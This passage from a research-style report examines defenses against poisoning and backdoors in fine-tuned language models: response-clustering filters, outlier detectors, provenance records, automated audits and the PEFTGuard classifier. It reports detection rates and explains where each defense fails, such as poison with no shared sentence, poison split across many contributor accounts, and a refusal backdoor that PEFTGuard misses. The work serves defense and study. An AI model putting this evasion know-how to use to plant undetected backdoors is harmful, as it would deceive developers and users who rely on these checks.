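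The second step makes the clustering easier because poison that makes up 1% of the full dataset is a much larger share of the suspicious examples. Unusual legitimate translations may also look suspicious, but they have little in common with each other, whereas the poisoned ones contain the same sentence.

On two Chinese–English translation datasets, RFTC, which compares responses, caught 96–99.8% of the poison from three attacks, with a false positive rate that rounds to zero. Attack success rates fell from 80–92% to zero. ONION, which looks for words that make a single sentence less natural, also stopped the attack that used rare trigger words, but it was far less precise, flagging 77% of the clean examples in one dataset and 85% in the other.

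Detection still depends on what the filter compares. GraCeFul, which clusters examples by their effect on a model's gradients, caught all the poison in one test and 34% in another. RFTC relies on the shared sentence, so it can't group poison that has no fixed output. Its last step also treats every cluster but one as poison, so it would delete clean data if it split the suspicious examples from an unpoisoned dataset into several clusters.

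The poisoned examples in Phantom Transfer share no sentence. Draganov and colleagues tried Activation Clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an outlier detector called Isolation Forest, and the attack still succeeded between 30% and 82% of the time. These methods look for examples that differ from a clean majority, so a dataset made entirely of poison was a poor test of them. Another method compared the poison with clean answers from the same model and searched for unusually frequent words. It flagged only 4% to 5% of the poison, about the share its designers had set it to flag in clean data.

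### Records of origin and audits

Provenance records state where each example came from, who submitted it and which model, if any, wrote it. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining these records with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model, but they did not test provenance. It could help because a defender may be able to detect that a dataset is poisoned without being able to tell which examples are. If she knows who contributed each example, she can count how many of each contributor's examples a weak classifier flags and drop everything from contributors whose counts are too high, so she doesn't have to judge examples individually.

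This works only when a contributor supplies many examples. In the calculation above, a contributor with 100 poisoned examples would produce about six flags instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An attacker could therefore divide the poison among many accounts, and the attack on crowdsourced mathematics data needed only 50 to 100 examples in total. Records can also be misleading, as with expired web domains. But good records let a developer choose trusted data to add, which lowers the fraction of poison and so weakens an attack like Phantom Transfer.

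An audit looks for the behaviour itself after training. When Draganov and colleagues asked models trained on the pro-Reagan data simple questions, such as what their favourite thing was, a judge decided that something was off in 100% of cases, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the suspect model and another reviews the conversation, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the unpoisoned one. The direct questions had an advantage because they closely resemble the ones the researchers used to measure the attack. An auditor who didn't know what to ask about might do worse.

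Asking the model direct questions and having it complete sentences such as "My loyalty is to" both worked much less well on the backdoor version. Audits are therefore least reliable for the behaviour that ordinary testing is most likely to miss. They also come after the developer has paid for the training run, and a positive result doesn't identify which data to remove.

Auditors can also train a classifier on labelled examples. One such classifier, PEFTGuard, checks whether the small set of weights added by a common fine-tuning method is poisoned. Al Mamun and colleagues included weights from their refusal attack in its training data, with different targets from those in the test. PEFTGuard detected several older attacks but classified all ten models poisoned with the new attack as benign.
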